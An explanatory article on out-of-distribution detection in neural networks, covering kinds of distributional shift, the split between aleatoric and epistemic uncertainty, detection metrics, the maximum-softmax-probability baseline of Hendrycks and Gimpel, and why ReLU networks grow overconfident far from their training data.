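# Out-of-distribution detection and distributional shift as sources of epistemic uncertainty in neural networks

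## What does it mean for an input to lie outside the training distribution?

Out-of-distribution detection is the machine learning task of deciding, while a trained model is in use, whether a new input is of the kind the model learned from. A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, and training sets those weights so that the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. A good fit gives some assurance about further examples of the same sort but very little about anything else. A network trained on chest X-rays from one hospital may later receive scans from a different machine, or a scan of a knee, and it computes an output for each in the same way. Researchers therefore look for a second number, reported with the prediction, that rises when the input is unfamiliar. Many also hope that this number measures the network's lack of knowledge, which statisticians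 call epistemic uncertainty. Showing that it does requires separate evidence, because a number can flag unfamiliar inputs well without measuring lack of knowledge.

### A cat-and-dog classifier and an airplane

Consider a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. It is a classifier, meaning that it assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Its last layer computes one raw score per class, called a logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

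pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponential makes every entry positive, and the division makes the entries sum to one. Logits of 2.0 for cat and 0.5 for dog give probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18.

If the cat-and-dog network receives a photograph of an airplane, it still computes only two logits, and softmax divides all the probability between cat and dog. At least one class must therefore get a probability of 0.5 or more. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so it can give a high probability even when both are low. Logits of −8.0 and −9.5, for example, also give probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18, so the network could classify a photograph that matched neither class as a cat with fairly high confidence.

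In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls the premise behind this design the closed-set assumption: the classes in the training data are the only ones that exist. Valdenegro-Toro advises against addressing this by adding a "neither" output and training on other images, unless the developer knows in advance which foreign inputs to expect. The possible foreign inputs are unlimited, and a network that has learned to reject some of them tends to fail on others.

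Supervised learning also assumes that all training examples, each an input x paired with its label y, are independent draws from a single probability distribution p(x, y), called the training distribution. Developers cannot observe this distribution directly and have only a sample from it. Evaluation normally assumes that test pairs come from the same distribution, and accuracy on held-out data carries over to use only to the extent that this assumption holds. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the training distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Nothing in the network restricts its inputs to the training distribution. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) point out in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that the space of inputs a network can process is much larger than the region its training distribution covers. For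 example, one can feed pictures of clothing to a classifier of handwritten digits.

### Ways for the data to change

Distributional shift is any difference between the joint distribution p(x, y) in training and in deployment. The joint distribution factors as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y), so we can ask which factor changed.

In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes while the relation p(y|x) between input and label stays the same. For example, a network trained on photographs of dogs might be given drawings of dogs, for which "dog" is still the right label. In label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change while each class looks the same as before. During a pandemic, one disease becomes far more common among people with a cough, though its symptoms don't change. In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same input needs a different label. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of the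 supermarket name Jumbo, which belongs to different companies in Chile and the Netherlands. Semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from the training data, such as airplanes.

Semantic and concept shift are worth distinguishing, although Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, treat them as the same thing. Concept shift keeps the same list of classes but changes which one is correct, whereas after a semantic shift no class on the list is correct. If only p(y|x) has changed, the shift cannot be detected from inputs alone, because each new input looks just like an old one. Label shift is nearly as hard to detect from a single input, since only the class proportions differ. Detection from single inputs is therefore mostly a matter of covariate and semantic shift.

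Researchers disagree about whether covariate shift should count as OOD. According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), some authors reserve the term for new classes, while others include changes of style, context or domain. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) take the first view in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used set of standard tests for image classifiers. They treat a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution because the classifier ought to recognize the dog. Valdenegro-Toro takes the second view and counts a dog of a breed missing from the training set as OOD. The choice between these definitions depends on what the detector is for. A detector that flags every unusual dog protects against errors the network might make on unusual dogs, but it also rejects the ones the network would have classified correctly.

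OOD inputs also range from near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, to far-OOD inputs, which plainly do not. Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes from airplanes to trucks, as one of their training sets. Their near-OOD images for it include CIFAR-100, which shows other objects such as bottles and apples, and their far-OOD images include SVHN, which shows house numbers. They removed 1,203 images from another near-OOD collection because the contents overlapped with CIFAR. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied to judge by resemblance, so for ImageNet they sorted the OOD collections by how badly existing detectors did on them. "Near" therefore means "hard" for ImageNet, so the finding that detectors do worse on its near-OOD images is true by construction.

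### Why there is no agreed definition

Defining an out-of-distribution (OOD) input as one "drawn from some other distribution" doesn't give a detector a usable test, because the detector receives one input at a time with no record of its origin. It has to go by some property of the input itself, and D'Angelo and Henning observe that there is "no universal mathematical definition" of what that property should be. By one common definition, an input x is OOD if its density p(x) under the training distribution falls below a small threshold. By another, x is OOD if it lies outside the distribution's support, the region where the density is above zero.

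*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) gives a one-dimensional example in which these ideas conflict. The training data are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A second source produces numbers with mean 0 and a much smaller standard deviation, say 0.1.

- If origin decides, every number from the second source is OOD.
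- If low density decides, those numbers are the least suspicious of all. Their average log density under the training distribution is −0.92, against −1.42 for the training data themselves.
- If support decides, nothing whatever is OOD, because a normal density is positive everywhere.

An input with low density can also come from the training distribution. The value 4 has a density about 3,000 times lower than the value 0, so a density threshold would probably reject it. Yet the training distribution produces a value at least that far from zero about once in 16,000 draws. Zhang and Wischik therefore distinguish detecting outliers, for which low density is a sensible test, from detecting inputs that come from a different distribution.

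Zhang and Wischik built their example to explain a result of Nalisnick and colleagues, who trained a model to estimate the density of CIFAR-10 images and found that it assigned higher density to SVHN's images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images. Density is an even worse guide to familiarity in high dimensions. Suppose that images made of 3,072 numbers, the size of a CIFAR picture, followed a standard normal distribution in every coordinate. The density would peak where all coordinates are zero, but nearly every sample would lie in a thin shell at a distance of about 55 from that point. A detector based on density would rate the center as the most familiar image, although no training image resembled it. One can instead define familiarity by that shell, known as the typical set, but D'Angelo and Henning note that this criterion applies to sets of inputs and not to a single input.

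*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) describes another weakness of density, which is that it changes with the choice of coordinates. If brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, all values have equal density. If we record the square of brightness instead, a picture with brightness 0.9 has one ninth the density of a picture with brightness 0.1, even though the pictures are the same. Support does not have this problem, since a reversible change of coordinates cannot move a point in or out of it. But if natural photographs occupy a thin surface within the space of all pixel grids, as many researchers suppose, a little camera noise pushes a photograph off that surface, and nearly every real picture becomes OOD.

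If the second source were known, the best possible test would compare the two densities at x. Zhang and Wischik take this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical theorem of statistics. In their example with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, any number within about 0.22 of zero is more likely to have come from the second source. Even this ideal rule, which catches 97% of the numbers from the second source, wrongly flags 17% of those from the first, because the two distributions overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) repeats the general point that overlap rules out perfect detection. In practice nobody knows the second source, so detection methods have to supply a stand-in for it, explicitly or implicitly.

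Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition in the earlier literature and proposed one. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability falls in regions to which the training distribution gives practically none. By this definition, a car labeled "car" is OOD for a collection of labeled animals. The narrow normal distribution above is not OOD for the wide one, because the wide one gives some probability to every interval. The definition therefore contradicts Zhang and Wischik on their central example. Besides its main definition, the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also gives a looser one, under which OOD inputs are those to which the model cannot generalize, or to which its makers do not want it to. This is probably closest to what users care about, but it yields no formula. Most experiments avoid the issue by taking two collections of images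 and declaring one of them OOD, so their results apply directly only to that pair.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Unfamiliarity relates an input to a distribution, while uncertainty concerns the input's label. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, and more data would not remove it. For example, a photograph may be so blurred that it could show either a cat or a dog, and more training photographs would not resolve the ambiguity. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) explain in *probly* that in such cases even someone who knew the true probabilities p(y|x) could not predict the label with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a classifier trained on 100 dogs and one cat, which fails on many cats but would improve with more pictures of cats.

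The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what one holds fixed. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modeling convention, since the same variability may fall on either side depending on the model class and input features. For example, ambiguity from a blurry image is irreducible while the camera stays the same, but adding a second, sharper camera removes it.

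To put numbers on the split, researchers need more than one model. They may train the same network several times from different random starting weights, which gives an ensemble. Or they may take the Bayesian route, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights in light of the data, and draw several settings from that distribution. Each model then outputs its own class probabilities for the input. The spread of one set of probabilities p is its entropy, H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, measured in bits. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 for an even split between two classes. The standard decomposition is

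entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information

The left side is total uncertainty. The average entropy counts as aleatoric uncertainty because it remains within each model. The mutual information between the label and the choice of model counts as epistemic uncertainty. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) describes it as the amount by which predictions would change if one knew which weights were correct. It is large when the models' predictions differ and zero when they are the same. In practice, one computes it by subtracting the average entropy from the total uncertainty.

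Two models and two classes are enough to see it work.

| Model A (cat, dog) | Model B (cat, dog) | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 |

The average prediction is the same in every row, so it cannot distinguish a blurred photograph from outright disagreement between the models. The last row illustrates a criticism by Wimmer and colleagues that Gillis and Trappenberg report. The two models favor different classes, which looks like real disagreement, but the formula classifies nearly all of the uncertainty as aleatoric because neither model is confident.

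Mutual information cannot exceed log₂ of the number of classes, and Aldomà and colleagues show that with M models it also cannot exceed log₂ M. That limit is zero when M = 1, so a single network's softmax output has no epistemic part under this decomposition, whatever the input. A low value also doesn't mean that a prediction is right. If both models gave the airplane (1, 0), every entry in the row would be zero.

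Much of the field relies on the expectation that an unfamiliar input should raise epistemic uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues write that it should be systematically higher on OOD inputs than on ID ones, and Gillis and Trappenberg write that it should be highest on OOD inputs. Training examples force the models to agree near the data but not elsewhere, so their predictions should diverge far from the data. D'Angelo and Henning point out that this requires the models that fit the data to agree on ID inputs and disagree on OOD ones. Some methods meet this condition, including certain Gaussian processes, which place probabilities directly on functions. But the definition of epistemic uncertainty does not guarantee it, and Aldomà and colleagues cite experiments in which aleatoric scores detected OOD inputs better than epistemic ones.

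### Calibration and the detection scores

Calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence and its accuracy, is one way to judge its probabilities. Of the predictions made with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Suppose a network makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 48 right, and 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right. The gaps are 10 and 0 percentage points, so the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 percentage points. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

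Calibration depends on both the network and the population of inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that good calibration on ID data is a weak predictor of behavior under shift. Running the cat-and-dog classifier on a set of airplanes is the extreme case. Its accuracy is zero and its confidence is at least 50%, so its calibration error is at least 50 percentage points, however well it was calibrated on cats and dogs.

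Detection needs other measures. A detector scores each input and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Here, a higher score means a stranger input. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of positive examples caught against the share of negative ones wrongly flagged. The area equals the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses at random.

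Suppose OOD is the positive class, two OOD inputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three ID inputs score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. There are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one OOD and one ID input. The OOD score of 0.9 is higher than all three ID scores, and 0.4 is higher only than 0.1. The OOD input therefore scores higher in four of the six pairs, so AUROC is about 67%. A tied pair would count as half.

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged inputs that are truly positive and recall is the share of positives caught. A common way to compute it is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each positive example. The first OOD input ranks first, with precision 1, and the second ranks fourth, with precision 2/4, so the average is 75%. With ID as the positive class and the ranking reversed, the same five scores give 81%. AUPR also depends on how common each class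 is. If each ID input appeared ten times, AUROC would remain at 67%, but AUPR for OOD would drop to 55%. For this reason, *Epistemic Deep Learning* recommends AUPR when OOD inputs are rare, and AUPR figures from tests with different proportions of OOD inputs are not comparable.

FPR@95 measures the share of OOD inputs accepted at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only three ID inputs, the threshold has to accept all of them, which means accepting scores up to 0.7. It therefore accepts the OOD input at 0.4 and rejects the one at 0.9, giving an FPR@95 of 50%. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On these five scores, that is 67%. A reader comparing two papers has to check which version each one uses.

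All three detection scores depend only on how the inputs are ranked, or on a single threshold in that ranking. Hofman and colleagues note that researchers most often use OOD detection as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty, but any other quantity that ranked the inputs the same way would have the same AUROC. A high AUROC can also hide serious individual failures. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, gave it pictures of clothing, and ranked both by the entropy of the predictions. The AUROC was 0.97, but some of the clothing still received very low entropy, and some real digits, mostly malformed ones, received high entropy.

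## Can a classifier's own confidence reveal unfamiliar inputs?

The simplest candidate for a detection score is the probability of the top class, which every softmax classifier already computes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested how useful this probability is by itself. They were concerned about classifiers failing silently, a problem they took from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. They report that a speech recognizer trained on clean recordings does very badly on noisy ones yet is often highly confident, which some of them had seen in their own work. A medical classifier could likewise give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody passes the case to a doctor. Amodei and colleagues therefore want a model to signal when it is doing badly, so that it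 can act cautiously or ask a person.

Hendrycks and Gimpel separate OOD detection from error detection, which means predicting whether the classifier has mislabeled an ID input. A badly written 4 that the network labels as a 9 is misclassified but not OOD. On the broader definition, a drawing of a dog may be OOD even if the network labels it correctly.

### The maximum softmax probability

For both tasks they use the same score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The procedure needs no extra training:

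1. Run the input through the trained network and apply softmax to the logits.
2. Keep the largest probability, which is the MSP.
3. Compare the MSP with a threshold fixed in advance, and flag the input if the MSP is lower.

A three-class network might give one input the logits (4, 1, 0). Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 58.3, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 54.6/58.3, or about 0.94. A second input has logits (1.5, 1, 0.5), and its MSP is about 0.51. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector accepts the first input and flags the second.

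Hendrycks and Gimpel report AUROC and AUPR rather than recommending a particular threshold. To set one, a developer could compute the MSP for held-out ID inputs and pick the value that 95% of the scores exceed. They also tried a score that uses all the class probabilities and measures how far they are from an even split. Its results were highly correlated with those for the MSP, so discarding the smaller probabilities seems to make little difference.

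### A poor probability that still ranks inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel's main finding is that the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is a bad measure of confidence but a useful way to rank inputs. The clearest case is a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which it classifies with an error rate of only 1.7%. When they gave the network images of Gaussian noise, its mean MSP was 91%, even though no digit is the right label for noise.

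Yet the MSP separates the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because most digits get an MSP even closer to 1. Detecting the noise therefore requires a very high threshold. Since the noise images have a mean MSP of 91%, more than four in five must have an MSP of at least 0.5, and a threshold of 0.5 would miss them.

A network's calibration can change without affecting how well its confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a two-class network's logits differ by 1 for one input and by 2 for another, giving maximum softmax probabilities (MSPs) of 0.73 and 0.88. Doubling every logit raises the MSPs to 0.88 and 0.98 but leaves accuracy unchanged. It also preserves the order of the inputs by MSP, so the AUROC stays the same.

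Hendrycks and Gimpel also cite the high MSP of wrong predictions, which averages 86% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. This is weaker evidence than the noise result, because a classifier that was always 90% confident and right 90% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, and its wrong predictions would still have an MSP of 90%.

The same split between calibration and ranking has since appeared in much larger models. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, gave multiple-choice questions to 14 chat-tuned language models. The MSPs were consistently miscalibrated, but in the models that did well on the questions, wrong answers tended to have lower MSPs than right ones. More accurate models were better at this ranking but were not better calibrated.

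### Results on images, text and speech

In error detection, the MSP had an AUROC of between 82% and 97% on nine tasks. It did best on MNIST digits and worst on IMDB, where the classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative. On MNIST, its AUPR with errors as the positive class was 48%, far above the 1.7% expected from a random detector. But averaged over the possible thresholds, about half of the digits it flagged had been classified correctly.

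For OOD detection, Hendrycks and Gimpel paired each training set with other data. The table gives a selection of their results.

| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC | Mean MSP on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | SUN, photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | SUN, photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| MNIST digits | Omniglot, handwritten characters | 96% | 86% |
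| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| MNIST digits | notMNIST, characters in typefaces | 85% | 92% |
| IMDB film reviews | Product reviews | 95% | 62% |
| 40 Reuters news subjects | 12 other Reuters subjects | 95% | 47% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 75% | 65% |
| Newswire, for part-of-speech tagging | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newswire, for part-of-speech tagging | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |
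| TIMIT, recorded English speech | The same speech with street noise | 100% | 52% |
| TIMIT, recorded English speech | Chinese speech | 85% | 64% |

For speech recognition, Hendrycks and Gimpel excluded the "blank" symbol's logit when computing the MSP. The recognizer outputs this symbol with high confidence at most moments, which hides the differences between normal and abnormal speech. The MSP therefore sometimes needs modification, even with a standard softmax.

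These figures may overstate how well MSPs detect OOD inputs. The paper describes the ID inputs in one place as all the test inputs and in another as only the correctly classified ones. Leaving out misclassified inputs makes detection easier, because they also tend to have low MSPs. In the tests against Gaussian noise, ID images make up 49% of the total for CIFAR-10 but 43% for CIFAR-100, although each dataset has 10,000 test images. This suggests that misclassified images were left out, since the CIFAR-100 classifier makes about four times as many errors.

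In most of the weak cases, the OOD inputs resemble the training data. The five newsgroups come from the same collection as the other fifteen, and Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblogs are unusually close to newswire in style. The tagger also works word by word, and common words appear in both weblogs and newswire. Words in the weblogs still have parts of speech, so the weblogs are an example of covariate shift, which would not count as OOD under the narrower definition.

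Resemblance to the training data only partly explains how hard an input is to detect. The 12 held-out Reuters subjects also come from the same collection as the training data, yet the MSP detects them with an AUROC of 95%. Gaussian noise looks nothing like a digit, but it is harder to detect than the handwritten characters of Omniglot. Detection depends on how closely the input's learned features, the numbers the classifier computes just before its final layer, resemble those of the training data, and this may differ from the resemblance a person sees.

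Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that the largest logit, a close relative of the MSP, mainly detects the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. They trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. An image from those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while an image from the other four activated about six. A wolf shown to the cat-and-dog classifier would have fur, ears and a snout, so few familiar features would be missing and its score would stay high.

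Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, reach a similar view by treating a deep network as a filter. Training keeps the features that separate the training classes and discards most other information. Inputs without those features tend to produce weaker activations or unusual combinations. Weaker activations bring the logits closer together. If all the activations behind the logits (4, 1, 0) were half as strong, the logits would be (2, 0.5, 0), ignoring any constant terms, and the MSP would fall from 0.94 to 0.74. Filtering doesn't lower confidence when an OOD input happens to produce the same features as a training class. Pearce and colleagues found that this overlap caused more of the failures on common image tests than extrapolation far from the data, the usual explanation for overconfidence.

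### Unfamiliar inputs that don't confuse the classifier

The MSP can respond to an unfamiliar input only if the input changes the class probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel built what they call an abnormality module to test whether the network held other useful information.

One detection method adds a decoder to a classifier, which tries to reconstruct the input from the classifier's internal representation. The classifier and decoder train together on in-distribution examples and are then frozen. A scoring module subtracts the reconstruction from the input, squares the differences, and passes them through further layers to produce a score between 0 and 1 for how normal the input is. These layers learn from clean training examples, labeled normal, and deliberately distorted copies, labeled abnormal.

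They tested the module on a new speech network, which takes 11 short frames of a TIMIT recording and predicts the speech sound in the middle one. They made the distorted copies by adding artificial white, pink and brown noise. The test set included recordings with noise from real places, such as airports, restaurants and trains, and a set of Chinese speech. The average AUROC rose from 80% with the MSP to 97% with the module. For restaurant noise, it rose from 68% to 95%.

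The gain was large because the noise hardly affected this classifier. It mislabeled 29.69% of the frames in the clean test recordings and, on average, 30.43% of those in the distorted ones. Its probabilities would therefore be expected to change little, even though the distorted recordings came from a different distribution. For the speech network in the table, by contrast, noise more than doubled the transcription errors, and the MSP detected every type of noise with an AUROC of at least 98%. The two networks differ in more than their robustness to noise, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it fits the idea that the more a shift disturbs the classifier, the more the MSP responds to it.

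Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, give a geometric version of the same point. One of the image classifiers they studied represents each picture by 768 features, and the MSP reduces these to a single number. For any picture, the MSP changes fastest along one direction in feature space. A small change along any of the 767 directions perpendicular to it leaves the MSP almost the same. An input can therefore differ from the training data in many ways that barely affect the MSP.

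If the only aim is to catch errors, rejecting noisy speech that the network classifies about as well as clean speech wastes usable predictions. Hendrycks and Gimpel argue that knowing the input has changed may still be useful in practice. For example, a developer might want to learn that a microphone is failing before the error rate goes up.

The comparison also favors the module because its scoring layers learned from examples of abnormal inputs, while the MSP used none. The test noises differed in kind from the training noises, but both were added to the same sort of recording. On Chinese speech, which is foreign in another way, the AUROC rose from 79% to 90%, the module's lowest result on the speech tests. On MNIST, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained the scoring layers on blurred, rotated and noisy digits, and the average AUROC rose from 93% to 100%. As Valdenegro-Toro warned, a network that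 has learned to reject some foreign inputs may still fail on others.

### What the paper established

Putting a threshold on softmax probabilities predates 2016. Bendale and Boult (2015) tried it in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* as a comparison for their own method. It helped somewhat, but only a small fraction of inputs from unknown classes got low probabilities. They described it as a way to reject uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes.

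Hendrycks and Gimpel added a common way to run the test. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showing how to evaluate detectors using existing datasets. Hendrycks is a co-author of the survey, but researchers do still follow the basic method, which is to train on one dataset, treat another as OOD, and report how well a score separates them.

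The paper also recommends that later researchers test on different kinds of data, since results on images may not carry over to text, and that they report the classifier's accuracy as well as both AUROC and AUPR. Accuracy is needed because a classifier that was always wrong would have a perfect AUPR for error detection, since everything it flagged would be an error. Researchers should compare a new method with the MSP of their own classifier, not with the numbers published in 2016, because architectures change.

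This last recommendation made the MSP a standard baseline. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found no method that beat it across a realistic range of causes of failure, although some did better on inputs from new classes.

The decision to treat errors and OOD inputs together has had less influence. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha et al., 2026) observes that most later work studies the two tasks separately, and shows how this can mislead. Li, Sha and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-100, one normally and one with CutMix, a technique that pastes pieces of training images into one another. The CutMix network was better at detecting MNIST digits as OOD but worse at detecting its own errors on CIFAR-100, so a researcher who tested only one of these abilities would choose a different network depending on which one they tested. They propose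 using two scores, each with its own threshold, and judging them by how well the whole system accepts correct predictions and rejects everything else.

Shin and Kim also find that OOD detection scores built from a network's features consistently do worse than the MSP at finding misclassified inputs. An input can be typical of the training data and still lie close to the boundary between two classes, where errors are common. The MSP is low near that boundary by design, but a score that measures unfamiliarity need not flag such an input.

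### Why one output cannot separate ambiguity from ignorance

The MSP is low whenever the probability is spread over several classes, whatever the cause. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the problem with two questions: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might reasonably answer both with probabilities of one half. Those probabilities don't show that only the question about the word could be settled by learning more, for example by checking a dictionary.

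Similarly, a softmax output of (0.5, 0.5) may come from a blurred photograph or from a network that has learned nothing relevant to the photograph. Under the earlier decomposition, a single network's uncertainty has no epistemic component that could distinguish the two cases.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this confusion in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. They added digits with several plausible labels to MNIST, called the result Dirty-MNIST, and trained networks on it. They then used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs and scored each input by the entropy of the softmax output, which tends to be high when the MSP is low. Entropy was high for the ambiguous digits, as it should be, but it was arbitrary for the clothing and overlapped with the values for both clear and ambiguous digits. The same OOD input could even get low entropy from one network and high entropy from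 another trained on the same data.

A low maximum softmax probability (MSP) can result from ambiguity as well as unfamiliarity. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain few ambiguous images, so ambiguity seldom causes a low MSP on these tests. The good results of 2016 therefore depend partly on the choice of data. In a hospital, where many ordinary scans are hard to read, the same detector would flag many familiar but ambiguous scans as unfamiliar.

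Pearce and colleagues take a more favorable view of softmax confidence. They argue that a score with no information about epistemic uncertainty should have an AUROC of 50% in OOD detection, whereas softmax confidence reaches 75% to 99%. They also report that methods designed for epistemic uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 percentage points. These results show that softmax confidence is related to unfamiliarity on the datasets they used, which they acknowledge have little aleatoric uncertainty. But missing features could produce the same ranking, so the results don't establish that the score measures lack of knowledge.

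*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) describes a mismatch between uncertainty about which label is right and uncertainty about where the input came from. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because if an ambiguous digit and a picture of a shirt have the same maximum softmax probability (MSP), every threshold either accepts both or flags both.

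## Why are networks often confident far from their training data?

Classifiers are often nearly certain about inputs unlike any they trained on. Softmax forces a classifier to divide all the probability among its classes, but that alone doesn't explain the near-certainty. For ReLU networks, the most common type, *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) provides part of the explanation. It proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the top probability as close to 1 as one likes.

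### How the logits grow

A network layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a simple function. In a rectified linear unit (ReLU) network, that function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The network is therefore piecewise linear. Flat boundaries divide the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

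The proof follows an input x as one multiplies it by a growing number α:

1. The inputs αx trace a ray from the origin through x.
2. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one never returns to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one and stays there.
3. In that last region, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows, so the logit with the highest rate pulls ahead of the others by an ever larger margin.
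4. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probability of the leading class tends to 1.

Suppose an input is a single number x, and a two-class network computes the logits (2x, −x). Its training examples lie near x = 1 for the first class and near x = −1 for the second. The network gives the first class a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−3x)), which is 0.95 at x = 1. The difference between the logits, 3x, grows without limit as x increases, so at x = 10 the probability differs from 1 by only about 10⁻¹³, although no training example lies near 10.

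The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers. It requires that no two classes have logits that respond identically to every change in the input within any region, since two such classes could stay tied however far out the input moves. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak because a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it. The theorem applies to "almost any" input because it excludes the rare directions in which the two leading logits grow at exactly the same rate.

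"Far away" here means that the input values are large. Pixel values have a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, so the ray soon leaves the set of valid images, and the theorem does not directly apply to images within that set. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by growing factors until a network assigned some class 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and 28.1 for an SVHN network, and most of the results were no longer valid images. When they clipped the values back into range, the CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. However, at a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, which leaves the image nearly white.

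The same CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 80% on house numbers, compared with 95% on its own test images. The theorem doesn't explain that 80%, because the pixel values in a photograph of a new class are no larger than those in a photograph of a familiar one. A more likely cause is the overlap between learned features that Pearce and colleagues described.

Some networks become less confident far from their training data. Hein and colleagues proved this for radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. Far from all the examples, every logit approaches zero, so the predicted probabilities approach an even split among the classes.

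### Scores that keep the size of the logits

The logits (10, 8) and (3, 1) both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, because each pair differs by 2. If familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits, softmax discards useful information. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) therefore used the largest logit itself, a score called max-logit. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combined all the logits into an energy:

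E(x) = −T · log(exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

The constant T is usually 1 for this purpose. Using −E is convenient because, like the MSP, it should be higher for more familiar inputs. At T = 1, −E is a smoothed version of the max-logit and exceeds it by at most log K, or 6.9 for 1,000 classes.

| Logits | MSP | Max-logit | −E |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 8) | 0.88 | 10 | 10.13 |
| (3, 1) | 0.88 | 3 | 3.13 |
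| (2, −1), the earlier network at x = 1 | 0.95 | 2 | 2.05 |
| (20, −10), the earlier network at x = 10 | 1.00 | 20 | 20.00 |

The log of the MSP is the max-logit minus −E. In the first row, this is 10 − 10.13 = −0.13, so the MSP is exp(−0.13) ≈ 0.88. Adding the same amount to every logit raises the max-logit and −E equally, so the MSP doesn't change.

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a score that would work with many classes. Many ImageNet classes look alike, so a clear photograph of a dog may produce high logits for several breeds. Softmax then splits the probability among them, which gives a familiar image a low maximum softmax probability (MSP) even though its max-logit stays high.

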